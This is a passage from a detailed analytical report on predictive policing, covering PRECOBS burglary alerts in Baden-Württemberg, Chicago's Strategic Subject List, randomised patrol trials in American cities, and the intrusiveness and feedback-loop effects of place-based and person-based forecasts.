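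Stuttgart usually sent about four officers at a time and Karlsruhe two or three. Both patrolled mainly by car, but officers in Karlsruhe spent almost a third of their patrol time on foot, compared with about a tenth in Stuttgart. In both areas officers spoke to residents, about eight times per alert, and sometimes handed out leaflets about burglary. These figures are approximate because their accuracy depended on how carefully each officer filled in the log. In Stuttgart, the hours entered often did not equal the number of officers multiplied by the length of the patrol.

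The second trial's experiment with withheld alerts, which a random number generator picked, also shows how much of the extra patrolling was due to the alerts. Gerstner and Dohse used GPS data to compare the time police cars spent in each circle with the 14 days before the burglary:

| Police area | Average rise in police presence, alert sent | Average rise in police presence, alert withheld |
|---|---|---|
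| Stuttgart | 178% (74 alerts) | 86% (56 alerts) |
| Karlsruhe | 31% (20 alerts) | 24% (20 alerts) |

In Stuttgart, police presence at the scene of a burglary rose even without an alert, but an alert roughly doubled the increase. In Karlsruhe, the difference is too small and the alerts too few to show that alerts changed the patrols. The GPS data also include cars that were only passing through, and in a village where police presence is normally close to zero, a single visit can multiply it.

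Staffing is part of the explanation. Burglary remained a priority in Stuttgart's personnel planning, and in the second trial the city could call on riot police for the patrols. Senior detectives in both areas told Gerstner and Dohse that these reinforcements are harder to get at short notice, because their numbers have to be planned in advance. Near-repeat alerts always come at short notice. In the winter of the first trial, riot police were mostly unavailable because of the large number of migrants arriving in Germany, so local officers had to handle most of the alerts during their normal shifts.

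### What officers thought of the alerts

Near the end of the first trial's evaluation, Gerstner surveyed more than 700 officers online. About half saw predictive policing as a promising concept, and about half took the opposite view. The survey included the statement that predictive policing "remains gazing into a crystal ball".

Support for continuing to use the software after the trial rose with rank, from 46 per cent in the group made up mainly of patrol officers to 57 per cent among middle managers and 65 per cent among senior managers. It was higher in Karlsruhe (62 per cent) than in Stuttgart (41 per cent).

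Officers who had to respond to many alerts were more likely to oppose keeping PRECOBS. Gerstner suggests two reasons. Some officers reported extra work, or other work left undone while an alert was active, and most of these complaints came from Stuttgart. Patrol officers also can't see the burglaries they prevent, so they can't tell whether a week of patrolling the circle did any good.

Stuttgart's officers handled 111 of the 183 alerts, so it is hard to tell whether their opposition came from the workload or partly from something else about the Stuttgart force. Workload is still a plausible cause, because the 183 alerts took up almost 9,000 hours of police time in six months, at 48 hours each. A rumour had also spread in Stuttgart that PRECOBS would save staff, which officers on extra patrols had good reason to resent.

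The operators who sent the alerts had a better impression. One Stuttgart operator recalled that patrol officers used to argue about being sent to streets where nothing ever happened. They argued less when the instruction came with a PRECOBS alert, and the word "alert" seemed to motivate them more than a remark that an area was busy. Three times when the experiment withheld an alert, patrol officers asked why there wasn't one. The operators also noticed fewer complaints in the second trial, when the riot police took over much of the work. But officers kept asking how many burglars the alerts had caught, which is a poor measure of a tool meant to deter burglary.

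These impressions come from interviews with only two operators, who had an interest in the software's success. They are compatible with the survey, since an officer can doubt that an order does any good and still accept it more readily because a computer produced it.

### A name on Chicago's list

Chicago's police regarded the 426 people on the first Strategic Subject List as "persons of interest". Each commander was responsible for the people in his or her district and was supposed to report on them at COMPSTAT meetings, where senior officers question commanders about crime in their areas.

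Headquarters gave commanders no set instructions and expected them to choose a suitable response for each person. It advised them to use, where possible, the city's existing strategy against gang violence, which allowed for tougher legal sanctions. Officers told Saunders and colleagues that they had used those sanctions against very few people on the list.

To find out what happened instead, the researchers carried out 43 interviews between October 2013 and June 2014, covering all 22 police districts. They found two main approaches:

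- In 7 districts, commanders assigned officers to find the listed people and make contact, usually at their homes.
- In 10 districts, commanders gave officers the names and told them to make contact if they noticed one of the people, especially if the person was acting suspiciously.

The other five districts combined the two approaches. A man on the list could therefore expect officers to visit his home in one district, while in another they might speak to him only if a patrol happened to recognise him. In most districts, contact was probably the whole prevention strategy, and officers had no guidance on what to say to the people they contacted.

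One district did more. Its commander, or someone acting for her, visited listed people or their families with a representative of a non-profit that coordinates services for former offenders. They told each person that he or she was at heightened risk of being killed. Fewer than 5 per cent of listed people lived in that district, and the researchers could not find out whether any of them received services.

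Senior officers gave the list little attention. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at 17 COMPSTAT meetings. In 33 of them nobody mentioned the list, in six someone mentioned it without discussing it, and in nine senior officers gave some guidance. The researchers found no sign that anyone followed up this guidance at the meetings.

One suggestion was that officers should stop arresting listed people for minor offences, since they would be released immediately, and look for ways to detain them for longer. Officers who did this would have been trying to lock up people whom the model had identified only as likely homicide victims.

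The list did lead to more recorded contact. Over the following year, 77 per cent of the people on it had at least one contact card, the form on which Chicago officers record an encounter. They averaged 8.6 cards each. They were about 50 per cent more likely to have a card than similar people who were not on the list, although officers may simply have filled in more cards for people whose names they had been given. Police already knew most of them well. Before the list existed, people on the list had averaged 41 contact cards each, compared with 12 for the other arrestees linked to homicide victims.

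Saunders and colleagues questioned whether the pilot had a prevention strategy at all. Of the two parts in the definition of predictive policing, the pilot had the forecast but hardly any police action designed to prevent the crime.

### How police used the scores later

The police gradually found more uses for the scores, most of which the Chicago Office of Inspector General documented in its 2020 review. The best known was the "custom notification", a visit to warn someone about the risk of violence and connect them with social services. AP's January 2020 report *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* describes police officers and outreach workers making these visits together. The score was one of several factors in deciding whom to visit.

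Officers offered help during these visits, but a visit could also put the person at a legal disadvantage later. Under a police order, someone who had received a custom notification could face harsher charges if he was arrested again, even if he had no convictions.

A second use was openly punitive. In the Targeted Repeat-Offender Apprehension and Prosecution programme, police and county prosecutors picked repeat offenders they considered likely to commit violent gang crime and prosecuted them more intensively, aiming to detain and imprison them. A district commander could use the score as one of ten possible criteria for selecting someone. According to AP, police also used the scores to identify people for "targeted busts".

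The scores were also one of four technical components of the gang violence strategy, which included operations against gang members and their associates. Police displayed the scores in a crime-mapping application too. In March 2015, officers began mentioning scores in the written accounts in arrest reports. Some reports stated that the person had no score, so officers were also looking up people who didn't have one.

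Any sworn officer could look up a score, even if their duties were unrelated to these programmes, and nobody monitored who did so or why. Several staff members, including a bureau chief, told the Inspector General's office that the scores were meant only for custom notifications, but written police orders also applied them to prosecution and gang operations.

Officers also disagreed about whom the scores described. One district commander put the share of gang members and associates at about 95 per cent, but the recorded share of members was 16.3 per cent. A district intelligence officer believed that everyone with a score was a gang member. Both would probably have treated a high score as evidence of gang membership, and some programmes that used the scores specifically targeted gangs. Two commanders told the office that they knew of no formal training on the models.

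According to the police and the model's developers at the Illinois Institute of Technology, later versions showed officers the risk factors behind a person's place on the list, which was meant to help them choose a response. A commander could then at least tell a man who had been shot twice from one with several weapons arrests. But the training material was out of date, and the programmes using the scores had different aims, so it is doubtful how much this helped.

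### Where the scores went

Senior technical staff told the Inspector General's office that no outside agency had access to the scores. The office found that three did:

| Agency | How it received scores | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Cook County Sheriff's Office | A data-sharing agreement signed in July 2015 | A voluntary programme for people in custody who were likely to experience violence, with help such as anger management, and a separate anti-violence effort in parts of the city |
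| Cook County State's Attorney's Office (the prosecutors) | Police records that sometimes included a defendant's score or tier | Not documented |
| Mayor's office | Emails about the previous day's murders and shootings, which sometimes mentioned whether a victim or offender had a score | Briefing |

Any other agency with access to arrest reports could read the scores quoted in them. Staff at these agencies said they had received no guidelines on how to use the scores, and the police did not monitor how the agencies used them.

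The sheriff's voluntary programme probably fits the forecast's purpose best, since it offered help to people who might otherwise be shot. The prosecutors' access is harder to connect with that purpose. A prosecutor deciding on a charge wants to know what the defendant did, but the score estimated whether he would be involved in a shooting, possibly as the victim.

### Why the same forecast led to different actions

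A PRECOBS alert covers a place for a week, and police are meant to patrol there during that time. The alert then expires, so the station can stop patrolling without anyone having to withdraw it. It would be of little use to a prosecutor or a mayor, because it contains no information about a person who might later come before them.

In Chicago, a person's score was part of their police record, so it could appear wherever the record was used. For example, a hypothetical man's score leads police to visit him in the spring to deliver a custom notification. In the autumn, they arrest him for carrying a small amount of drugs. The arrest report includes his score, which prosecutors may read, and the spring visit allows them to charge him more severely. Each step makes the next more serious, even though nobody made a single decision to treat him as dangerous.

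After the police shut down the scoring programme, the Inspector General's office recommended that they delete the scores, which had often been out of date, from their databases, rewrite the orders that mentioned them and inform commanders and intelligence officers. The police also had to make sure that other agencies could no longer receive scores by indirect routes such as email. The custom notification programme continued, with people referred to it in other ways.

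The two responses also reached different people. During the first PRECOBS trial, officers made an estimated 3,000 identity checks in 183 circles. They chose whom to stop, and most of those people would have had no further connection with the alert. In Chicago, 426 people averaged 8.6 contact cards each in a year, almost 3,700 in total, and a person who had already had one was likely to have more. Some of those contacts would have happened without the list.

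It is also much easier to check whether police acted on an alert than on a score about a person. An alert specifies an area and a period, so Gerstner could use the GPS positions of patrol cars to see that police presence rose in nearly all the alert circles. No such test exists for a score, because it could lead to a visit, a prosecution or nothing. Saunders and colleagues had to ask commanders what they had done and count contact cards.

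The contrast comes partly from how each force set up its programme. An alert leaves officers free to decide whom to stop, and in Karlsruhe alerts hardly changed the patrols. Forecasts about people can also come with limits. Chicago's later forecasts covered 18 months, so the police could have deleted each score after that period. They could also have let only the staff who arranged the visits see the scores, and written down what a score could and could not be used for. The Inspector General's office recommended that any future programme have a written policy, restricted access, and separate guidance for likely victims and likely offenders.

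## Whether acting on the forecasts reduced crime

Recorded residential burglary in Germany fell by about 30 per cent between 2015 and 2017. Many forces that bought forecasting software in 2015 could therefore have claimed success two years later even if the software had no effect. To measure its effect, researchers have to estimate how many burglaries there would have been without it.

### Why a fall in crime proves little

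In 2017, burglary fell in every German state, including those without forecasting software. In Baden-Württemberg it peaked in 2014, a year before PRECOBS arrived, and then began to fall. Gerstner and Dohse mention a tougher burglary law and cooperation between state police forces as possible reasons, but consider the decline unexplained.

The timing of adoption also tends to make the software look more effective than it is. Police usually try something new after a bad year, and an ordinary year tends to follow a bad one. Suppose a district averages 100 burglaries a year and chance moves the figure between 80 and 120. If the police buy software after a year with 120, the next year will probably be closer to 100. A return to 100 would be a fall of 17 per cent, even if the police never used the software.

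A comparison group helps separate the effect of the forecasts from the general trend in crime, which affects both groups. Atlanta's police tried PredPol in two zones in 2013. According to the R Street Institute, crime fell by 8 per cent in one and 9 per cent in the other, and rose in the zones without it. This is better evidence than a before-and-after figure alone, but the two zones may already have been different from the rest, for example because they had just had a year of unusually high crime. Randomly assigning where or when police use the forecasts deals with this problem, because any other differences between the groups are then due to chance and shrink as the groups get larger.

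### PRECOBS without a control group

The first Baden-Württemberg trial of PRECOBS, in the winter of 2015–16, had no random assignment, so changes in burglary are weak evidence of the software's effect. Burglary fell in Stuttgart, but it had also fallen the winter before. In the city of Karlsruhe it rose by 58 per cent.

Gerstner therefore looked only at near repeats, which the alerts were meant to prevent. He used the Near Repeat Calculator to test whether burglaries still clustered within 500 metres and seven days of each other more than chance would explain. They had generally done so in the near-repeat areas in earlier winters, but the clustering there was no longer statistically significant in the trial winter. It continued across each of the two police areas as a whole. Even in the city of Karlsruhe, where burglary was rising, near repeats became less common in the areas with automatic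 alerts.

Successful patrols would produce this result, but so could the choice of areas. The developer had picked areas where near repeats had been common, and places picked for an unusually high past figure tend to fall back towards the average. Every near-repeat area was active during the trial, so Gerstner had no similar areas without alerts to measure this effect.

He also found that in Stuttgart, alerts with more patrol hours, checks and conversations with residents had fewer follow-up burglaries. An alert with a response at the 75th percentile of intensity had about 0.23 fewer than one at the 25th. But the intensity of the response was not randomly assigned, so something else may have caused both the heavier patrols and the lower number of burglaries.

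### The trial with withheld alerts

For the second trial, in 2017–18, the evaluators wanted a proper experiment. They could have assigned areas at random, but the evaluation of North Rhine-Westphalia's SKALA had done this and had too few cases for a useful result. Random assignment would have been even harder with PRECOBS because the fringe areas overlap, many near-repeat areas never produce an alert, and operators who knew the areas could have made "free" forecasts for the ones left out.

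The evaluators randomised the alerts. After accepting a forecast, the operator entered its number in a web application, which randomly selected whether to send or withhold the alert, with equal probability. Operators could override the selection if burglaries clustered in an unusual way, and they did so five times. Gerstner and Dohse describe this as the first true experiment in an evaluation of police measures in Germany.

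Over the winter, the operators sent 95 alerts and withheld 76. The evaluators then counted further burglaries within 500 metres and seven days:

| Type of alert | Withheld: no burglary followed | Sent: no burglary followed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 12 of 18 (67%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Created by operators | 47 of 56 (84%) | 46 of 63 (73%) |
| Free | 1 of 2 (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| All | 60 of 76 (79%) | 71 of 95 (75%) |

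Sending the automatic alerts seems to have helped, while sending the operators' alerts seems to have made things worse, but neither difference is statistically significant. The difference for all alerts combined is not significant either. Over the developer's larger area, however, results for the operators' alerts were significantly worse when police sent them than when they did not.

Gerstner and Dohse suggest that operators often create an alert when burglaries are already clustering, so the offenders may be hard to deter. That could explain why patrols achieved little, but not why burglaries were more common after sent alerts than after withheld ones, because alerts were sent or withheld at random. The most likely reason is a chance difference between the two groups.

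The evaluators then used regression models, which can hold other factors constant, to estimate the effect of sending an alert. The model with no other factors estimated 0.16 fewer follow-up burglaries per alert sent. If alerts had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur in about 31 of 100 such trials (p = 0.31). Statisticians usually call a result significant only if p is below 0.05.

When the model also included the change in police presence, the distance to the near-repeat area, the distance to the nearest junction with a motorway or federal road, and the type of alert, the estimate grew to 0.29 fewer burglaries per sent alert and became statistically significant. For automatic alerts alone, it was 0.53, based on 40 alerts. The effect was largest near the junctions. At 500 metres from one, the model predicted 0.7 follow-up burglaries after a withheld alert and 0.3 after a sent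 one. At two kilometres, the figures were 0.29 and 0.12.

An effect of 0.29 would mean that sending an alert prevented roughly two-thirds of follow-up burglaries, since withheld alerts were followed by only about 0.42 burglaries on average. The difference in the published counts is much smaller, with 34 burglaries after the 95 sent alerts (0.36 per alert) and 30 after the 76 withheld ones (0.39 per alert).

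Adjusting for road junctions is reasonable, because the sent alerts happened to be slightly closer to junctions, where burglaries were more likely to have follow-ups. This put the sent alerts at a small disadvantage. Adjusting for police presence is harder to defend, because alerts are supposed to work through extra patrols, and an estimate that holds police presence constant no longer measures the whole effect of sending an alert. The evaluators also tried several models, and the effect became significant only when they included the distance to junctions. The figure of 0.29 is therefore a hint that alerts may work, but much weaker evidence than a clear difference in the counts would have been.

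The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. At least one burglary followed 21 per cent of the withheld alerts. If sending an alert reduced that share to 16 per cent, a trial would need more than 900 alerts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. At 171 alerts a winter, that would take about 11 winters. Falling burglary made an effect even harder to detect. Stuttgart had about 20 per cent fewer cases than in the first trial's winter, and the Karlsruhe area had about 45 per cent fewer.

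Police also increased their presence after withheld alerts, though by less, which would make any effect of the alerts look smaller. On the other hand, the evaluators could not measure displacement, where offenders move elsewhere instead of giving up. If a burglar avoided the patrolled circle and broke into a house in the next town, the evaluators would have counted a burglary as prevented.

If the estimate of 0.29 burglaries prevented per alert is right, Stuttgart's officers logged roughly 270 hours for each burglary prevented, at an average of 79 hours per alert, although they would have spent some of those hours in the area anyway. Gerstner and Dohse leave open whether the benefit justifies the effort, and question whether Stuttgart's many operator alerts and heavy use of officers served their purpose.

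### American trials of place-based forecasts

The most favourable result comes from Los Angeles. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested the aftershock model behind PredPol in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the software and a crime analyst separately marked twenty boxes, 150 metres square, for each 12-hour shift in a division. A random draw decided which set the patrols received. The maps looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew that there were two kinds. Officers had to spend any patrol time not already committed in the boxes and police whatever they saw.

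The draw assigned 249 days to the software and 261 to the analysts. Randomising days suited a forecast whose boxes move every day. It also let the researchers count crime across the whole division, so the patrols would not look successful if a burglar just moved a few streets away.

Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the software's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent. Patrols using the analysts' maps had less than half that effect, and it was not statistically significant. These estimates are based on how crime varied with the time officers spent in the boxes, which was not randomised. Officers have more spare time on quiet days, so patrols could seem to prevent crime when they don't. The same bias should affect days using either method, so it does not easily explain why the software did better. A stronger objection is that finding one effect significant and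 the other not does not prove that the two differ.

The researchers were also not neutral, as they included two of PredPol's founders and an LAPD officer. The R Street Institute notes that several had a financial stake in the company. The trial limited how far such interests could affect the result by choosing maps at random and not telling officers which they had. *Micro Places*, an entry in the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's database of policing studies at George Mason University, rates the trial "very rigorous" and the practice "effective". The LAPD's inspector general later concluded that there was not enough data to show that PredPol had reduced crime.

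Police in the English county of Kent never sent the forecasts to patrols, so that part of the study tested only how accurate the forecasts were. Some accounts, including the R Street Institute's, nevertheless say the study also reduced crime there.

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, used their own statistical model to forecast property crime by block. In 2014, three RAND researchers, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, evaluated it in a trial that randomly assigned areas either to use the forecasts or to continue their usual hot spot mapping and patrols. Areas that used the forecasts had no significant reduction in property crime compared with the others. The researchers suggested that the programme may not have worked, that the trial may have had too few areas to detect an effect, or that some commanders may not have carried out the programme as planned.

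Philadelphia's trial compared different ways of using the same forecasts. The city had 22 police districts, and Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, left out the airport and the district with the least crime. They then randomly assigned the other 20 to four groups of five:

- **Awareness.** Officers heard about the forecast areas at roll call and went there when they could.
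- **Marked car.** Officers also heard about the areas, and one marked police car patrolled only there.
- **Unmarked car.** This was the same except that the car was unmarked and the officers wore plain clothes.
- **Control.** Officers patrolled as usual and had no access to the software.

The software was HunchLab, bought in 2018 by the company now called SoundThinking. It marked cells of about 150 by 150 metres for an eight-hour shift each day. The test covered property crime for three months and violent crime for another three.

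In the marked-car districts, property crime in the forecast cells was 31 per cent lower than expected, and 40 per cent lower in the eight hours after the car's shift. Nothing else produced a meaningful reduction, and some results showed more violent crime than expected. Ratcliffe and colleagues think the reductions in property crime were probably too small to affect the total across a district or the city.

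The contrast between the marked and unmarked cars is plausible, since a car can only deter a thief who recognises it as the police. But the cells were so small that few crimes happened in them with or without patrols, so a handful of thefts could change the percentages a lot. Offenders don't know when a car will return, which may explain why the effect was larger after it left than while it was there, but with so few crimes the difference may also be chance.

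Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) later asked whether researchers can design such experiments to detect a statistical effect. Small effects are difficult to detect. Suppose a flagged cell has a 5 per cent chance of a burglary each day and patrols reduce it to 4 per cent. Even if each day in each cell counted as a separate observation, a trial would need about 6,700 observations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference. Larger cells would include more crime, but a patrol car could cover only a smaller share of each one.

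Police can also respond to near-repeat forecasts by warning residents instead of sending patrols. Groff and Taniguchi (2018), in *Micro-Level Policing for Preventing Near Repeat Residential Burglary*, tested this in a randomised trial in Baltimore County, Maryland, and Redlands, California. After a burglary, volunteers working with the police warned residents in the surrounding zone in person or left a card on the door. The warnings had no significant effect on burglary. The Baltimore County trial took 15 months instead of the planned four.

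The randomised trials of police patrols differ in what they compared:

| Trial | What chance decided | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2011–13 | Whose map patrols used each day | Analysts' maps | 7.4 per cent less crime with the software; no significant effect with analysts |
| Shreveport | Which areas used the forecasts | Usual hot spot mapping and patrols | No significant reduction in property crime |
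| Philadelphia, from 2015 | How each district responded to the forecasts | Usual patrols without forecasts | 31 per cent less property crime than expected in forecast cells with marked cars; no meaningful reduction otherwise |
| Baden-Württemberg, 2017–18 | Whether each alert went out | The usual response to a burglary | No significant difference in the counts; 0.29 fewer burglaries per alert after adjustment |

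The Los Angeles and Shreveport trials tested whether software improves on the maps that police already have. The other two tested whether forecasts and extra patrols together improve on ordinary policing. The second test is easier to pass, because patrols concentrated in hot spots often reduce crime however police choose the hot spots. Mohler and colleagues cite an earlier Philadelphia experiment in which areas with foot patrols for 16 hours a day had 23 per cent fewer crimes than similar areas without them. The city chose those areas using three years of crime records, without forecasting software.

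Risk terrain modelling, which scores places by features such as bars and bus stops, has a better reputation. The R Street Institute reports that interventions designed for the places it identified reduced crime in several cities, including Newark and Kansas City. Part of the benefit may come from the interventions, since knowing that robberies are linked to a badly run car park makes it easier to decide what to do about them.

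Newer evidence is scarce. A 2024 systematic review of place-based forecasting, summarised by the R Street Institute, screened 161 studies. Only six met its highest standard, which required random assignment, a field test and accounting for displacement of crime. The institute's July 2026 overview cites no newer field trial.

### The Chicago evaluation

Chicago's police were unwilling to choose people for the Strategic Subject List at random, so Saunders and colleagues had to look for other comparisons. They studied only the first version of the list, which had 426 names.

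They first modeled the city's monthly homicides from 2004 onward, using a time-series model that accounted for the seasons because Chicago has more killings in warm months. From April 2013, just after commanders received the list, there were 3.9 fewer homicides a month than the model predicted, compared with a long-run average of 38 a month. The drop was statistically significant.

The researchers then ran placebo tests, in which they pretended that the list had started in other months. The tests also found a significant fall of 4.2 homicides a month with a false start in October 2012, and a fall of 6.3 with one in February 2013. The list could not have caused falls that began before it existed. Homicide had already been falling, and the list had not made it fall any faster.

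Next the researchers compared the listed people with similar people who were not on the list. This was possible because police staff had not chosen names strictly by score, which left some high scorers off the list. The comparison group came from the 17,754 other arrestees with links to homicide victims. The researchers gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, past arrests, police contacts and risk score. After weighting, the comparison group had an effective sample size of about 273. The groups matched closely on most measures, with an average of 18.9 past arrests for the listed people and 18.1 for the others. The match was poorer on risk score, which averaged 269 for the listed people and 209 for the others, so the researchers adjusted for that separately.

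They then compared what happened to the two groups over the next year:

| Outcome | Odds for listed people relative to the comparison group | p |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |

The list had no detectable effect on whether people were victims, but it may still have had one. Given the published margin of error, the true figure for shooting victims could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4, a large benefit, to about 1.7, considerable harm.

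The only significant difference was in arrests for shootings, based on nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group. The researchers tested five outcomes, including a combined one, which made it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance.

If the difference is real, the list may have provoked people into shooting someone. Saunders and colleagues doubt this, because nobody they interviewed reported a surge in shootings and the listed people were no more likely to be victims. They could not settle the matter because the files gave the date of the shooting for only five of the nine arrests. Four of those five shootings happened after the list came out.

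Closer surveillance might also have helped police catch more gunmen. But extra contact with police accounted for almost none of the difference in arrests.

Saunders and colleagues prefer the explanation police gave them, that officers checked the list for possible suspects after a shooting. This fits the evidence better, because a detective can look up a name without stopping anyone in the street. If this explanation is right, the list helped police solve shootings but did not prevent them. The researchers suggest that it may have improved justice, but that depends on whether police arrested the right people. Detectives who start from a list will arrest more people on it, including some who are innocent, and the study counted arrests, not convictions.

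Another possible explanation is how staff chose the names, because they also drew on police intelligence. If they favoured people whom officers already suspected of violence, those people would have had more arrests for shootings even without the list. The researchers could match people only on recorded facts, and they acknowledge that unrecorded differences may remain.

The Chicago Police Department responded within days of the study's publication with *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). Its main objections were that the researchers had evaluated version 1, while the police were already using version 5, which they described as more than three times as accurate, and that the study had tested the intervention rather than the prediction model. The department did accept that the intervention's effectiveness "could not be demonstrated during its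 first few months".

Both objections are correct but limited. The police described the intervention as an early form of the custom notification, though only one of the 22 districts made formal visits of that kind during the pilot.

A better model also does not mean that the police used it more effectively. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found in 2020 that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5, although an extension of the federal grant had specified evaluating versions 5 and 6. The police had therefore responded to a negative result by citing a version whose effect on violence nobody had tested.

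### Finding the point of failure

A simple calculation shows how the quality of the forecasts and the quality of the police response combine:

share of crime prevented = C × A × D

- C is the share of all crime that happens in the flagged places or involves the flagged people.
- A is the share of that crime for which police act on the forecast in time.
- D is the share of crimes that the action then prevents.

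If the forecasts capture 10 per cent of a city's burglaries, police act in time on 80 per cent of those, and patrols prevent a quarter of the burglaries police act on, the city has 2 per cent fewer burglaries. Ordinary variation from year to year would hide a reduction that small. If any of the three rates is zero, the patrols prevent no burglaries, and the crime figures alone cannot show which rate is zero.

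In Chicago, the list included three of the city's 405 homicide victims, so even a perfect intervention could have saved only three lives, or 0.7 per cent. The researchers could never have seen such a small effect in the monthly totals. The forecast failed, and the police made the failure worse by altering the selection.

The police response was also weak. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some commanders may have hesitated because the model had identified these people as potential victims. They describe several ways such a programme could work, including help that changes a person's motives, a credible threat of punishment, and detention. Most districts relied on extra contact, which provided little of any of these. People on the list were not significantly more likely to be arrested, and most of those arrested were free again within hours or days.

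Philadelphia's design makes the causes easier to separate because all three groups with forecasts used the same software. The awareness districts may have failed at A, since officers busy answering calls may seldom have reached the cells. Officers in the unmarked cars did not have to answer ordinary calls, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluated programmes. Their patrols took place but did not measurably reduce crime, which points to D.

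In Baden-Württemberg, police in the Karlsruhe area seem to have largely failed to act on the alerts, since patrols there hardly changed. Patrols did increase in Stuttgart, so if the alerts seemed to have little effect there, either the extra patrols deterred few burglars or the trial was too small to detect the reduction in burglary.

Researchers in Shreveport could not tell whether the programme was ineffective or police had not fully carried it out. The same uncertainty remains for Chicago. Resolving it would take a trial that randomly assigns some of the flagged people to a clearly defined intervention, such as a home visit with an offer of help.

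## How intrusive each kind is

A police forecast is intrusive to the extent that police use information about people's lives to make it, or treat people differently because of it. Four questions help to judge this:

- Whose data do police use?
- Does the forecast single out a person?
- What happens to people as a result?
- Can those people learn of the forecast and contest it?

PRECOBS and Chicago's list give very different answers:

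| | PRECOBS alert | Chicago score (version 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Burglary victims | People whom police had arrested, including their injuries as victims |
| Singles out a person? | No | Yes |
| What happens | Extra patrols and identity checks, usually for a week | A visit, closer attention, a tougher prosecution or nothing |
| Notice and challenge | Occasional public warnings; the alert soon expires | Often none until police visit; no clear way to remove a score |

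People who prefer place-based tools usually argue along these lines:

1. Place-based tools need no data about the people they affect.
2. A forecast that names nobody burdens nobody in particular.
3. Place-based tools therefore intrude less than person-based ones.

PredPol's founders made a strong version of this argument. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) quotes their claim that the software uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, "eliminating any personal liberties and profiling concerns". The argument concludes that forecasts about places are less intrusive than forecasts about people, which could be true even if both premises are exaggerated.

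### Whose data a map needs

A burglary record contains the home's address, roughly when it was empty, how the burglar got in and what he took. This is why the PRECOBS program in Baden-Württemberg had to assign each burglary to a unit of at least five households. The grouping keeps exact addresses out of the forecast, but the operator still sees the details of the case.

The forecast also affects burglary victims, since the patrols go to their street, so the first premise is false for them. It is closer to the truth for passers-by, because PRECOBS needs no information about someone officers happen to stop inside the circle.

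Some place-based tools use more data about residents. North Rhine-Westphalia's SKALA uses bought-in data on purchasing power and on couples with two incomes and no children. Residents who go out to work can therefore raise the forecast for their neighbourhood of about 400 households, even if they have never had contact with the police.

Even so, these data are less sensitive than Chicago's, which included gunshot injuries, drug arrests and gang affiliation, all linked to named people. The first premise is exaggerated, but the comparison it supports is sound for PRECOBS and PredPol.

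### Who gets stopped in a forecast area

A PRECOBS alert names no suspect, so officers on patrol have to choose whom to check.

Several officers in German-speaking countries told Egbert and Krasmann that they looked for cars with foreign or out-of-town number plates and for people who did not seem to fit the neighbourhood. One officer described "Eastern bloc" plates as typical of offenders. Another thought that behaviour mattered more and that a Western European who acted strangely would also attract attention. A third said that in a very international city it was hard to tell who belonged in an area.

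Officers also became more watchful inside a forecast area. They drove more slowly, turned down the car radio and opened the windows to listen. Forecasts are meant to have this effect, but it makes a person walking down the street more likely to attract suspicion during an alert than at other times.

Egbert and Krasmann warn of an ecological fallacy, which is drawing a conclusion about individuals from a figure about a group or an area. Suppose a circle has a one-in-three chance of a burglary this week, two burglars would commit it together, and 2,000 people live in or pass through the circle. The chance that a randomly chosen person there is one of the burglars is about 1 in 3,000. An officer who assumes that each person there has a one-in-three chance of being a burglar overestimates that chance by a factor of 1,000.

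The second premise is therefore false. Because the forecast names nobody, officers have to choose whom to check, and the people they choose have often given no reason for one except looking foreign or out of place. The interviews don't show how often this happens, and some of the checks would have taken place without an alert. A check is probably a brief burden for most people, but the burden falls on some groups more than others.

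### The feedback loop

Place-based forecasts can also burden particular groups by sending police to the same neighbourhoods again and again. The mechanism is a feedback loop:

1. Police record more offences in an area, perhaps because they have patrolled it more.
2. The software ranks that area higher.
3. Police send extra patrols there.
4. The patrols find offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.
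5. The new records raise the area's rank in the next forecast.

In a hypothetical city, areas A and B have the same amount of drug crime. The police have ten patrols, and each finds ten drug offences a month wherever it goes. Four patrols always work in each area, and the software sends the other two to the area with more recorded crime. At the start, A has 51 recorded offences and B has 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

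| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Drug offences committed each month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offences on file at the start | 51 | 49 |
| Patrols each month | 6 | 4 |
| Offences found each month | 60 | 40 |
| Offences on file after six months | 411 | 289 |

After six months, the files show 42 per cent more drug crime in A, although the two areas were identical throughout. A commander who looked only at the files would conclude that the software was right about A.

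The gap also depends on how police respond to the forecast. If they had divided all ten patrols in proportion to the records, A would have received 5.1 patrols and B 4.9, and the gap would have stayed at 51 to 49. It grows because all the extra patrols go to the highest-ranked area, and police forces use maps of top-ranked boxes in the same way.

The Los Angeles points scheme created the same loop for individuals, since it counted police contacts.

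### The Oakland simulation

Kristian Lum, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, and William Isaac tested this mechanism with police records from Oakland, California. To find out whether the records were skewed, they needed an estimate of drug crime that did not come from the police. They made one by combining a 2011 national health survey that asked people about drug use with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographic make-up.

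According to the survey-based estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and on low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records for every day of 2011 and noted which map squares it flagged. Targeted policing of those squares would have affected Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at about 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

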